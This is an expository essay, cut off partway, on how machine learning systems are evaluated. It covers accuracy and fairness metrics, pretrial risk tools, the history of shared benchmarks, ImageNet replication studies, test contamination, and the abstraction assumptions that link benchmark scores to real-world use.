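# Benchmark Scores, Social Context and the Abstraction Traps in Machine Learning Evaluation

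## How machine learning systems are scored for accuracy and fairness

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a spam filter, a programmer collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted and runs a procedure that finds patterns distinguishing spam from ordinary email. The result is a model, a function that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. Hospitals use such models to select patients for extra care, and many American courts use similar statistical scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

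Researchers usually judge a model by how often it is right on a fixed set of cases whose answers they already know. A court or hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know what will happen to the people it serves once staff start acting on the model's answers. Accuracy measured on other people's data provides at best part of that information, and how large a part, and what should supply the rest, is disputed. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which compares training methods, from application-centric evaluation, which tries to predict how a model will work among the people and machines around it. They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision and found that the evaluations mostly suited comparing training methods.

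### Test sets, benchmarks and leaderboards

A model can score perfectly on examples it has already seen by memorising them. Researchers therefore split their data into training data, which they use to build the model, and a test set, which they use only for scoring. A benchmark is a fixed dataset together with a metric, a formula that turns right and wrong answers into a number. Researchers use benchmarks to score and compare systems on a task. Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks the entries.

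In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of benchmarking, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use the MNIST benchmark as their example. The task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to the chapter *Datasets* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. In February 1999, error rates on the MNIST leaderboard ranged from 12% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for a neural-network system. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the task as solved.

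On its own, such a score is a tally over 10,000 old images. For a model f and a test set of n examples, each with features xᵢ and a recorded answer yᵢ, the tally of errors is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's output matches the recorded answer, is one minus this figure. What people usually want is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average error over all the cases that the same source could ever produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that are enough to make the tally a sound estimate of that average. The test examples must have played no part in building the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from one distribution. Statisticians shorten this last condition to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Researchers normally cut the training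 data and the test set from one pool, so that both come from the same distribution, and 175 of the 195 papers with model evaluations in the sample that Hutchinson and colleagues read used test data of this kind.

The estimate then holds for new cases from that distribution, but new data can fall outside it surprisingly easily. *Datasets* recounts an experiment in which Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field, although models that did better on the old images generally still did better on the new ones. If scores change that much on a careful copy, they could easily change more on cases from a hospital that nobody had in mind when the dataset was made.

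### What accuracy counts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. A pretrial risk tool gives the judge a score that estimates, from facts about the person and their record, how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again if released. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is a simple formula by machine learning standards. It combines nine factors, including the person's age and any pending charge, into scores for three outcomes. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps courts use the tool, lists these as failure to appear in court, new criminal arrest and new violent criminal arrest. According to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), the developers built the tool from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. They then checked it on another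 500,000 cases from a different mix of jurisdictions, which is a harder test than using cases held out from the original pool.

To illustrate what a score contains, suppose a court releases 1,000 people, a tool had flagged 150 of them as likely to miss court, and 100 do miss it.

| | Missed court | Came to court |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

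Researchers call this table a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the tool predicted the event, which in this case is an unwelcome one. Three common metrics come straight from the cells:

- Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / everyone = 870/1,000 = 87%.
- Precision = true positives / everyone flagged = 60/150 = 40%.
- Recall = true positives / everyone who missed court = 60/100 = 60%.

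A rule that flags nobody would be right about the 900 people who turn up and wrong about the 100 who do not. Its accuracy would be 90%, three points higher than the tool's, but it would be useless to the judge. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, makes the same point with a model that always predicts that a person will not have a fatal traffic accident. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would have returned to court, and a false negative may lead to a missed hearing, but each lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

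Many tools produce a graded score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. If the score is the true probability of the event, a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors. Where false alarms are worse than misses, the threshold should be higher. Researchers who do not want to choose a threshold often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2019) notes that studies of pretrial tools often use AUC. Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that it helps much with decisions about using a tool, because it averages over a range of thresholds, most of which the user will never apply.

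### When one average covers two groups

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The model gives the right answer for 95% of group A (760 people) and 70% of group B (140 people). Its overall accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, the same as that of a model that is right 90% of the time for both groups. The overall figure does not show that group B, a fifth of the people tested, accounts for 60 of the 100 errors.

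The same arithmetic affects developers' incentives. Raising group A's accuracy from 95% to 100% adds 40 correct answers, as does raising group B's from 70% to 90%. Either change brings overall accuracy to 94% and has the same effect on the model's leaderboard rank, so a developer focused on rank will choose whichever is easier.

The obvious remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting the score separately for each group of people or kind of case. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes a free software library that does this once the user supplies the recorded answers, the model's predictions and a column of group labels. Disaggregated evaluation takes little effort, yet Hutchinson and colleagues found it rare in their sample of papers and found no fairness analyses. Those papers dated from 2017 onward, when the field already knew about the problem.

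Accuracy scores for separate groups can mislead. Group B has only 200 people, so its score has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, compared with one and a half points for group A. A high score can also reflect how easy a group's outcomes are to predict. The Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census and popular in fairness research, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. *Datasets* reports that a standard model is right about 85% of people overall, 91% of Black people and nearly 93% of women. Much of the difference comes from the base rate, meaning how common the predicted outcome is within a group. Almost all the Black people and women in the data earned less than the cutoff, so a rule that answered "less" for all of them would also have been right nearly every time. Their higher scores therefore don't show that the model favours them. For this reason,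 fairness researchers also compare the kinds of error a model makes for each group.

### Fairness as a second score

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's outputs or errors between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, and *Classification* reduces them to three basic ideas. Here, Y = 1 means that the event happens (the person misses court), Ŷ = 1 means that the tool predicts it, and A is the person's group. P(B | C) is the probability of B among people for whom C is true.

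**Demographic parity** requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The outcome Y does not appear in the formula, so the metric is easy to compute but also easy to satisfy with bad decisions. The textbook gives the example of a hypothetical company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits then do worse on average, which gives their group a bad record that the company caused.

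**Equal error rates** require the tool to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper line requires the tool to flag the same share of people who miss court in each group, and the lower line requires it to wrongly flag the same share of people who return. Critics usually object that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalizing them makes predictions less accurate than they could be for some people. Defenders answer that the metric shows who is harmed by the mistakes, and that if nobody can lower a group's error rate, perhaps machine learning should not be used for that decision.

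**Equal predictive value** requires a flag to carry the same meaning whoever receives it:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

and likewise for people whom the tool does not flag. If 40% of flagged people in one group go on to miss court, then 40% of flagged people in the other group should too. Ordinary training often gets close to this without anyone trying. The textbook's authors trained a standard model on census data from California, Texas and Florida with no fairness constraint, and its scores meant nearly the same thing for each of the three largest racial groups. A developer who reports that a tool passes on this metric may therefore have done nothing about fairness at all.

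When base rates differ between groups, a tool that makes mistakes usually cannot meet all of these requirements at once, so anyone who chooses a metric is also deciding which inequality to accept.

Once a developer has chosen a fairness metric, it can be calculated like any other score. If a tool flags 25% of one group and 10% of another, its demographic parity difference is 15 percentage points. The library that Weerts and colleagues describe can plot each candidate model as a dot, with overall performance on one axis and a fairness metric on the other. It can also train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping, say, the gap in false negative rates between groups under a set limit. This is an improvement on a single average. But both metrics are calculated from the same few columns of data, and the library's makers warn that nobody can guarantee fairness this way, because many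 of the causes of unfairness are social. They add that it is sometimes right to argue against using the system at all.

### The system around the model

Weerts and colleagues call fairness a sociotechnical challenge. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) traces the concept to 1949, when researchers from London's Tavistock Institute began the first of several field projects in British coal mining. Through these projects, they came to treat the miners and their equipment as one system.

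A pretrial risk tool is part of such a system. Each jurisdiction draws up its own table for turning PSA scores into conditions of release, so the same score can lead to different treatment in different places. APPR explains that the judge typically knows about the person's job, housing and family, may hear from the prosecution, the defence and victims, and always makes the final decision. A confusion matrix includes none of this. The recorded outcomes are also less reliable than they look. The mathematics in *Classification* assumes that acting on a prediction cannot change the outcome, but when a judge jails someone whom the tool flagged, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Sources also describe the predicted event differently. The Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a short explainer on the California courts' website, refers to the likelihood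 that a defendant will commit a new crime, whereas APPR refers to a new arrest. An arrest is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know, and whether it captures crime is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

Supporters and critics of these tools often argue about different parts of the system. According to the Connecticut Sentencing Commission's summary, supporters say that the tools predict better than individual decision-makers do and could reduce detention without endangering the public. Critics say that the tools may add to racial disparities in criminal justice. A test set can partly establish whether the tools predict better, but whether they reduce detention depends on what judges do with the scores.

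Four views have formed about what to do with benchmark scores. Defenders of shared benchmarks hold that ranking models on common test sets has driven the field's progress. Moritz Hardt argues this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), while accepting nearly all of the critics' objections. Critics of abstraction, which means describing a system only by its inputs and outputs, hold that benchmark scores miss the social and political conditions that determine whether a system helps or harms. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) extends this objection to fairness metrics, and *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) applies it to generative AI. Researchers who borrow from psychological testing, including Freiesleben and Zezulka, would keep the scores but require anyone who draws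 a conclusion from one to state the assumptions behind it and provide evidence for them. Advocates of field tests, qualitative study and public participation would rather observe systems where people use them and give the people affected a say in what counts as working.

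## The case for shared benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can concede that a score is narrow and still argue that, if everyone uses the same one, it lets thousands of strangers find out which of two methods works better. They also argue that researchers who can't make this comparison tend to fool themselves. Their best historical evidence comes from speech recognition, which lost most of its American funding before it had such a score.

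### The common task method

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories research executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, published a letter attacking speech recognition research. He wrote that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything certain from them: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Three years earlier, a committee led by Pierce had persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. The linguist Mark Liberman argues in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, that these two interventions halted most American work in both fields.

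Pierce wanted engineers to wait until the science was ready. From 1972 onward, Jelinek's group at IBM instead fixed the training and testing material, chose a metric that a computer could calculate, and compared algorithms by their scores. Charles Wayne brought the idea to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, when he started a speech programme there in 1986, and he made research groups compete on the same terms. Liberman calls this the common task method. In its strict form, it requires a shared dataset, a shared metric and a test set whose answers the organisers keep hidden. One early product was TIMIT, a collection of ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. According to *Datasets*, a prototype came out on CD-ROM in 1988, and TIMIT already had the now-standard split between training and test data.

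The method solved the problem Pierce had complained about. A group could no longer win money just by giving an impressive demonstration or building an elaborate system, because the funder looked at the error rate. In DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, the best AI of the day could not beat so-called dumb statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Many researchers hated this system of evaluation at first and likened it to being back in kindergarten. But it let newcomers join without first having to invent a task and collect data, and it showed funders gradual progress years before there was a product to sell. By Liberman's account, small improvements over decades made speech recognition and machine translation quite workable without any major breakthrough.

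TIMIT also shows that shared benchmarks did not solve the problem of unrepresentative data. Of its 630 speakers, 578 were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments, so the average error rate could hide failures on other speakers.

### Donoho's argument from reproducibility

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) turns this history into a general theory of why some fields move fast. He argues that machine learning does because its researchers have reached "frictionless reproducibility", where anyone can rerun and modify someone else's experiment within minutes. In his account, this requires shared data, shared code that others can run, and challenges, which are set tasks with a metric, competitors and a public leaderboard.

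Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and a challenge are all necessary by considering what happens when each is missing. Without shared data, which is the usual situation in clinical research, outsiders cannot repeat the work. Without shared code, they learn who won but cannot build on the winning method. His examples are the Netflix Prize, a contest with a $1 million award for predicting film ratings, and DARPA contests that let entrants keep their methods secret. Without a challenge, researchers can rerun each other's analyses but few have a reason to, because there is no agreed task or score to beat. Donoho reached this last conclusion against his own inclinations. As a young statistician, he had known much looser data challenges, in which an interesting view of a dataset counted as a result.

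When researchers share a benchmark, someone reproduces the leading result, modifies the method and posts a better score, which rivals then try to beat in the same way. Donoho thinks this cycle matters more than any single invention, including deep learning. He argues that if deep learning had not won the 2012 ImageNet contest, other methods would have improved in much the same way given the same investment. He points to earlier challenges involving faces, fingerprints and voices, in which researchers reached human-level performance with older techniques.

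This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without deep learning. Donoho's account also contains a rival explanation, the growth of the world's computing budget, which he estimates at perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began. The evidence that challenges help is stronger than the evidence that they were the main cause. His theory also fits the present awkwardly, because some of the largest AI companies, as he notes, keep their methods secret. By his own criteria, the contest among them looks more like the Netflix Prize than the open exchange he credits with the progress.

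### Scores fall, but the order mostly holds

The case for shared benchmarks assumes that a method that wins on the shared test set would also win elsewhere. Statisticians had good reason to doubt this, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model against the same test answers will end up fitting the quirks of those answers. Their rule was to lock the test set away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes.

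In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the two image test sets to measure this damage. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, which the original makers had used, kept to a similar upload period, and hired workers from the same online labour market to check the labels. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Rank, old to new |
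|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on old images) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 to 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 to 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet (winner in 2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 to 64 |

Every model lost between 11 and 14 points, yet the order barely moved. To find out why the scores fell, Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts. With R̂ for error on a test set and R for average error over the whole source, as before:

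R̂_new − R̂_old = (R̂_new − R_new) + (R_new − R_old) + (R_old − R̂_old)

The first bracket is luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, it should come to about one point either way, far too little to explain the drop in accuracy. The last bracket, the one statisticians feared, is the amount by which years of tuning had inflated the models' scores on the old test set. If it were large, recent models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had tuned against the old answers for longest, but they lost the least. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69.

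The remaining explanation is the middle bracket, that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of their candidate images. A small difference in how workers filter photographs can therefore move accuracy by ten points. This makes it hard to read 83% as a fact about a model, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether one model is better than another.

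Still, a careful copy is a weak test, because the new images came from the same website and fell into the same classes, and the models had all learned from the original ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) deliberately removed these similarities. They built a dataset of ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, from pictures scraped off the web. They chose classes unrelated to ImageNet's and selected images by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, so no human checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known architectures (neural network designs) from scratch on this noisy data, with an equal tuning budget for each.

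All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that there may be nothing special about ImageNet except its scale and diversity, and that researchers competing on a quite different dataset could have made the same improvements.

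The strength of this evidence depends on how close the models' scores are. The nine architectures were landmarks from a decade of work, with big gaps between them. In the replication by Recht and colleagues, the models that changed places at the top were within half a point of each other. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) argues that many things besides a better algorithm can make a method look superior, and one would expect this to happen when the lead is only half a point. Salaudeen and Hardt also acknowledge earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets. So there is strong evidence that AlexNet's successors were better than AlexNet, but much weaker evidence that this month's leader is better than the runner-up.

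### Language models and Hardt's proposed repair

Language models, which are trained to predict text and underlie today's chatbots, complicated the simple comparisons possible in image recognition. ImageNet competitors trained on the ImageNet training set, but developers of language models train them on much of the internet and seldom disclose exactly what the data included. One developer may have included thousands of exam-style questions and another almost none. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and argue that it may explain why one family of models seems superior to another. When they adjusted for it, most of the reported cases of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, also disappeared.

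Their adjustment is to give every model the same lessons before the exam. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They first scored the models as they were. They then fine-tuned each model, which means training it a little further, on the training data of each benchmark and scored it again. To see whether two benchmarks agreed about the order, they used Kendall's τ:

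τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A Kendall's τ of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. When the models were scored as they were, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs (ignoring ties). The two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly more, with a τ of 0.55, even though they test the same skill. After the models received equal preparation, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

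This is the strongest evidence that the old stability still exists underneath, but it has limits. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and outsiders cannot use the method on a model that its company will not let them train. The method also ranks models by their potential after further training, which may differ from what a user gets on opening the app. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs no special training data and similarly brings the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

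Hardt's position is more pessimistic than his results might suggest. In his essay, he lists the usual charges against benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming, perpetuate social biases and rest on poorly paid labelling work, and then says, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In its introduction to an October 2026 interview with him, Quanta Magazine summarises his view as that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable. He argues that benchmarks succeeded for decades without anyone knowing why, so nobody knows whether they will continue to succeed now that conditions have changed. He proposes a science of benchmarks to work out when a ranking deserves trust.

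Some of that science already exists, and much of it finds problems with popular fixes. One fix is to average many benchmarks into a single ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, where no method of combining votes is perfect, and reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the top models. Another is the dynamic benchmark, for which people keep collecting new questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A third is to let one language model grade another. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. Where annotators are unreliable,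 however, a benchmark's maker does best to collect a single label per example, so a large and somewhat messy test set is less of a problem than it looks.

### Do higher scores mean more ability?

A ranking could be stable and still measure nothing that anyone cares about, such as skill at multiple-choice questions. To rule this out, defenders need evidence from outside the benchmark, and mathematics has recently supplied some. FrontierMath is a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When its Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

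Over roughly the same period, AI began to settle open mathematical problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four.

The open problems matter here because their answers, unlike those to test questions, could not have leaked into the training data. If the FrontierMath scores had come mostly from memorisation, there would be no reason to expect discoveries alongside them. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, though, since a proof is right or wrong wherever one checks it. It is much less clear that a rising score on a medical exam would go with better care on a ward. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it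 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

### Gaming, contamination and private test sets

Elsewhere, memorisation is a serious worry. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports a deliberate attempt to cheat by training BART, a small and fairly old language model, on public test questions. It compares BART's scores with the best on HELM, a well-known public leaderboard. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, BART got 92.0% and the leaderboard's best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 80.9%. On a set of legal tasks, BART got 99.9% and the best honest entry got 75.7%, even though BART would be a poor choice of legal assistant.

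Cheating on this scale would be easy to spot, because BART is obviously weak at everything else. Contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data by accident or carelessness, is harder to detect. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no published figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and outsiders cannot measure the overlap without seeing the data.

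Some practices that look like teaching to the test are legitimate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The resulting model was specialised when the method targeted a single benchmark, but had broadly useful abilities when it targeted a varied set. If the benchmarks are good and there are enough of them, developers who chase scores may end up building better models. This supports the case for shared benchmarks, but it also makes the choice of benchmarks more important, since developers will pay less attention to whatever the benchmarks leave out.

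The standard defence against memorisation is to keep the test private. In 2006, Netflix held back about three million ratings, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner of its competition. A private test set stops a developer from training on the exact questions, but not on similar ones. The public also has to trust whoever holds the answers, who may be selling services to the companies being tested.

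In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market to study the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction. Six AI companies decided each month where to invest, guided partly by their scores on 13 benchmarks, while 51 types of customer chose among them. In some runs language models played the companies, funders and regulator, and in others fixed rules did. The researchers gave each company's model a true level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. A benchmark score was a weighted average of these abilities, and a customer's satisfaction was another average, weighted by what the customer needed.

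When all 13 benchmarks in the simulation went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and grew on three (clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following). It grew on those three because a private test rarely weights abilities exactly as its public version does. For example, a model with ability 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning scores 0.57 on a public medical test that weights them 65% and 35%. If the private version weights them equally, the model scores 0.60, although neither the model nor doctors' satisfaction with it has changed. The simulated companies had put more into reasoning than into knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded reasoning, so the shift in weights raised all their scores.

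Dave and colleagues checked this explanation by making the tests private while leaving the weights alone, and the consistent pattern disappeared. But they chose the weights themselves, and they calculated "satisfaction" with a formula, without data from actual customers. With a different starting set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. They offer the result as a hypothesis and have not shown that any real benchmark behaves this way. Still, it suggests that someone who builds a private test should check that it covers the same mix of skills as the public one, because keeping a test secret does not by itself make it measure what its users need.

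### What a ranking leaves undecided

Careful defenders of benchmarks claim less than their critics sometimes suppose. Salaudeen and Hardt treat benchmarks as a tool for advancing science, but warn that stable rankings do not make scores valid measures of a model's capabilities. Their view on this is close to that of Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), who object in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* to presenting benchmarks as tests of "general" ability but do not deny that they are useful.

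A ranking is also not enough to decide whether to use a system. A hospital that knew only the order of the nine architectures would know which one to try first, but not whether the best was right 85% of the time, as on ImageNet, or 60%, as on ImageNot. Whether that one is good enough depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how staff use its answers, and finding that out takes trials with the people who will use it.

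## The case that benchmark scores leave out social and political conditions

Critics argue that researchers report benchmark rankings so routinely that buyers and regulators now treat them as a guide to what a model will do for a city's residents or a hospital's patients. Some also argue that benchmarks help determine whose research counts as progress and whose lives the tests describe, and that powerful companies benefit. Good evidence supports the complaint that benchmarks leave out social context, but the political argument combines reliable counts with inferences that are much harder to check.

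### What 200 papers measured

Hutchinson and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what researchers evaluate. They read 200 papers: 100 from a leading conference on language processing (2017 to 2021), 75 from one on computer vision (2019 to 2021) and 25 from a 2021 meeting on medical images. All but five of the papers evaluated a machine learning model.

| What the paper reported | Papers, out of 195 |
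|---|---|
| Results on test data from the same distribution as the training data | 175 |
| Results on test data from a different distribution | 53 |
| Accuracy, error rate or a close relative | 76 |
| A test of statistical significance | 31 |
| Error bars or another measure of spread | 26 |
| A fairness analysis | 0 |

The rows overlap because many papers used several metrics or both kinds of test data. About 87% of the papers reported scores without indicating how much chance might have affected them. Few showed examples of the model's errors. Two papers used a dataset from 2003 to test how well a model picks out names in English text, and that dataset can't include anyone who has become famous since.

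Most of this is defensible in a paper that only compares training methods, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the same evaluation to decide whether to deploy a model.

### How "understand the system" becomes "count the right answers"

Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that people must make, usually without noticing, to treat accuracy as a guide to whether a model is fit for use. They write each as an approximation, in notation that is closer to shorthand than to mathematics.

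A hypothetical city housing department gets more repair requests than its plumbers and electricians can handle. It is considering a model that labels each tenant's message urgent or routine. The seller tested the model on 2,000 old messages and reports 94% accuracy. But the department wants to understand the model together with its ecosystem, which includes the tenants, the office staff, the repair crews and the law on landlords' duties.

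The chain begins with **consequentialism**, the ethical view that only its consequences make an action right or wrong:

Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem)

The department now asks only how much good the model will do. It no longer asks how the seller made the model, including whether tenants agreed to let a company train software on messages about their homes and illnesses. It also no longer asks what the city owes tenants, including whether they have a right to an explanation when the city makes them wait. A defender can resist this step more easily than the others. A drug trial measures effects on patients while an ethics committee separately checks that they consented, and nobody takes the trial report to deny that consent matters. But this reply works only if somebody carries out the separate check.

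The next assumption is **abstractability from context**, and it removes the most:

Utility(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y)

X is the tenant's message, Y the recorded right answer and Ŷ the model's answer. The formula omits the dispatcher, although it matters a great deal whether she checks every label or stops reading the routine pile. It also omits how tenants react, for example by learning that the word "flood" brings a plumber quickly. Selbst and colleagues' five traps concern this kind of omission. The formula also treats Y as a fact, but in the old records Y is whichever box a clerk ticked, and clerks may disagree about whether black mould in a child's bedroom is urgent. A model could match the clerks 94% of the time by reproducing a policy on mould that tenants have fought for years.

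Under **input myopia**, the evaluator ignores the message once the model has labelled it:

Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y)

The score could be much lower than 94% for tenants who are still learning English, and nobody can find that gap without going back to X. X is also needed to check whether a small change of wording, such as "radiators cold" instead of "no heating", changes the label.

**Quantifiability** turns what remains into a single average:

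Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E[Utility(ŷ, y)]

Averaging a score across people assumes that one number can express the effect on each person and that it makes sense to average those numbers. It treats a newborn's night without heating, a plumber's wasted trip and the humiliation of being disbelieved as amounts of the same thing. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a fairness paper that expresses the cost of detention "in units of crime prevented". They think this conversion is riskiest for underrepresented groups, because a model may affect them in different kinds of ways that developers are less likely to know about. Some conversion is unavoidable, since officials have to weigh unlike things against each other whenever they set a budget. The criticism is most justified when the conversion is hidden inside a metric that nobody chose for that purpose.

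The fifth assumption is that all **failures are equivalent**:

E[Utility(ŷ, y)] ≈ P(ŷ = y)

Every right answer is now worth 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose the seller's model made 120 mistakes, of which 100 were routine jobs marked urgent and 20 were emergencies marked routine. A rival model makes 80 mistakes, but 60 of them are emergencies marked routine. The rival scores higher, at 96%, even though it would leave three times as many emergencies waiting.

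Last comes **test data validity**:

P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

The primed letters stand for the old test messages, and the plain letters stand for the messages the department will receive. If the old messages were emails and the new ones arrive through a phone app, the new ones may be shorter and in more languages. Some will also come from tenants who have learned how the model responds to the word "flood" and choose their wording accordingly. Using the model will then have changed the data, and even a fresh test set will go out of date.

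Newer test data, separate counts for each kind of mistake, heavier weights for the worse ones, and scores for each group can repair much of the damage done in the later steps. No statistic can recover what the first two steps remove, because nobody recorded it in the dataset. Fairness metrics therefore answer the critics only in part. As Hutchinson and colleagues point out, an evaluator who compares recall or precision between groups drops the assumptions of input myopia and equivalent failures but keeps the other four. An evaluator who tests a model on unfamiliar data typically drops only the last of the six.

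They deny that they are attacking a "strawman" who relies on accuracy alone. They also accept that evaluators may be unable to avoid every assumption, but want evaluators to state and examine the ones they keep. Their argument doesn't prove that accuracy is a bad guide in any particular case. An app that distinguishes pasta shapes, for example, could satisfy all six assumptions well enough. Finding out how often the assumptions fail in practice, and how badly, would require studying systems in use rather than surveying research papers.

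### Why a dataset cannot stand for "general" ability

The housing department has a specific use in mind for its model, but many of the most famous benchmarks aren't tied to any particular use. Their makers or users present them as tests of general abilities such as "language understanding". Raji and colleagues compare them to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book, which supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a Muppet, walks through rooms with names like The Tall Hall and The Carrot Room, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

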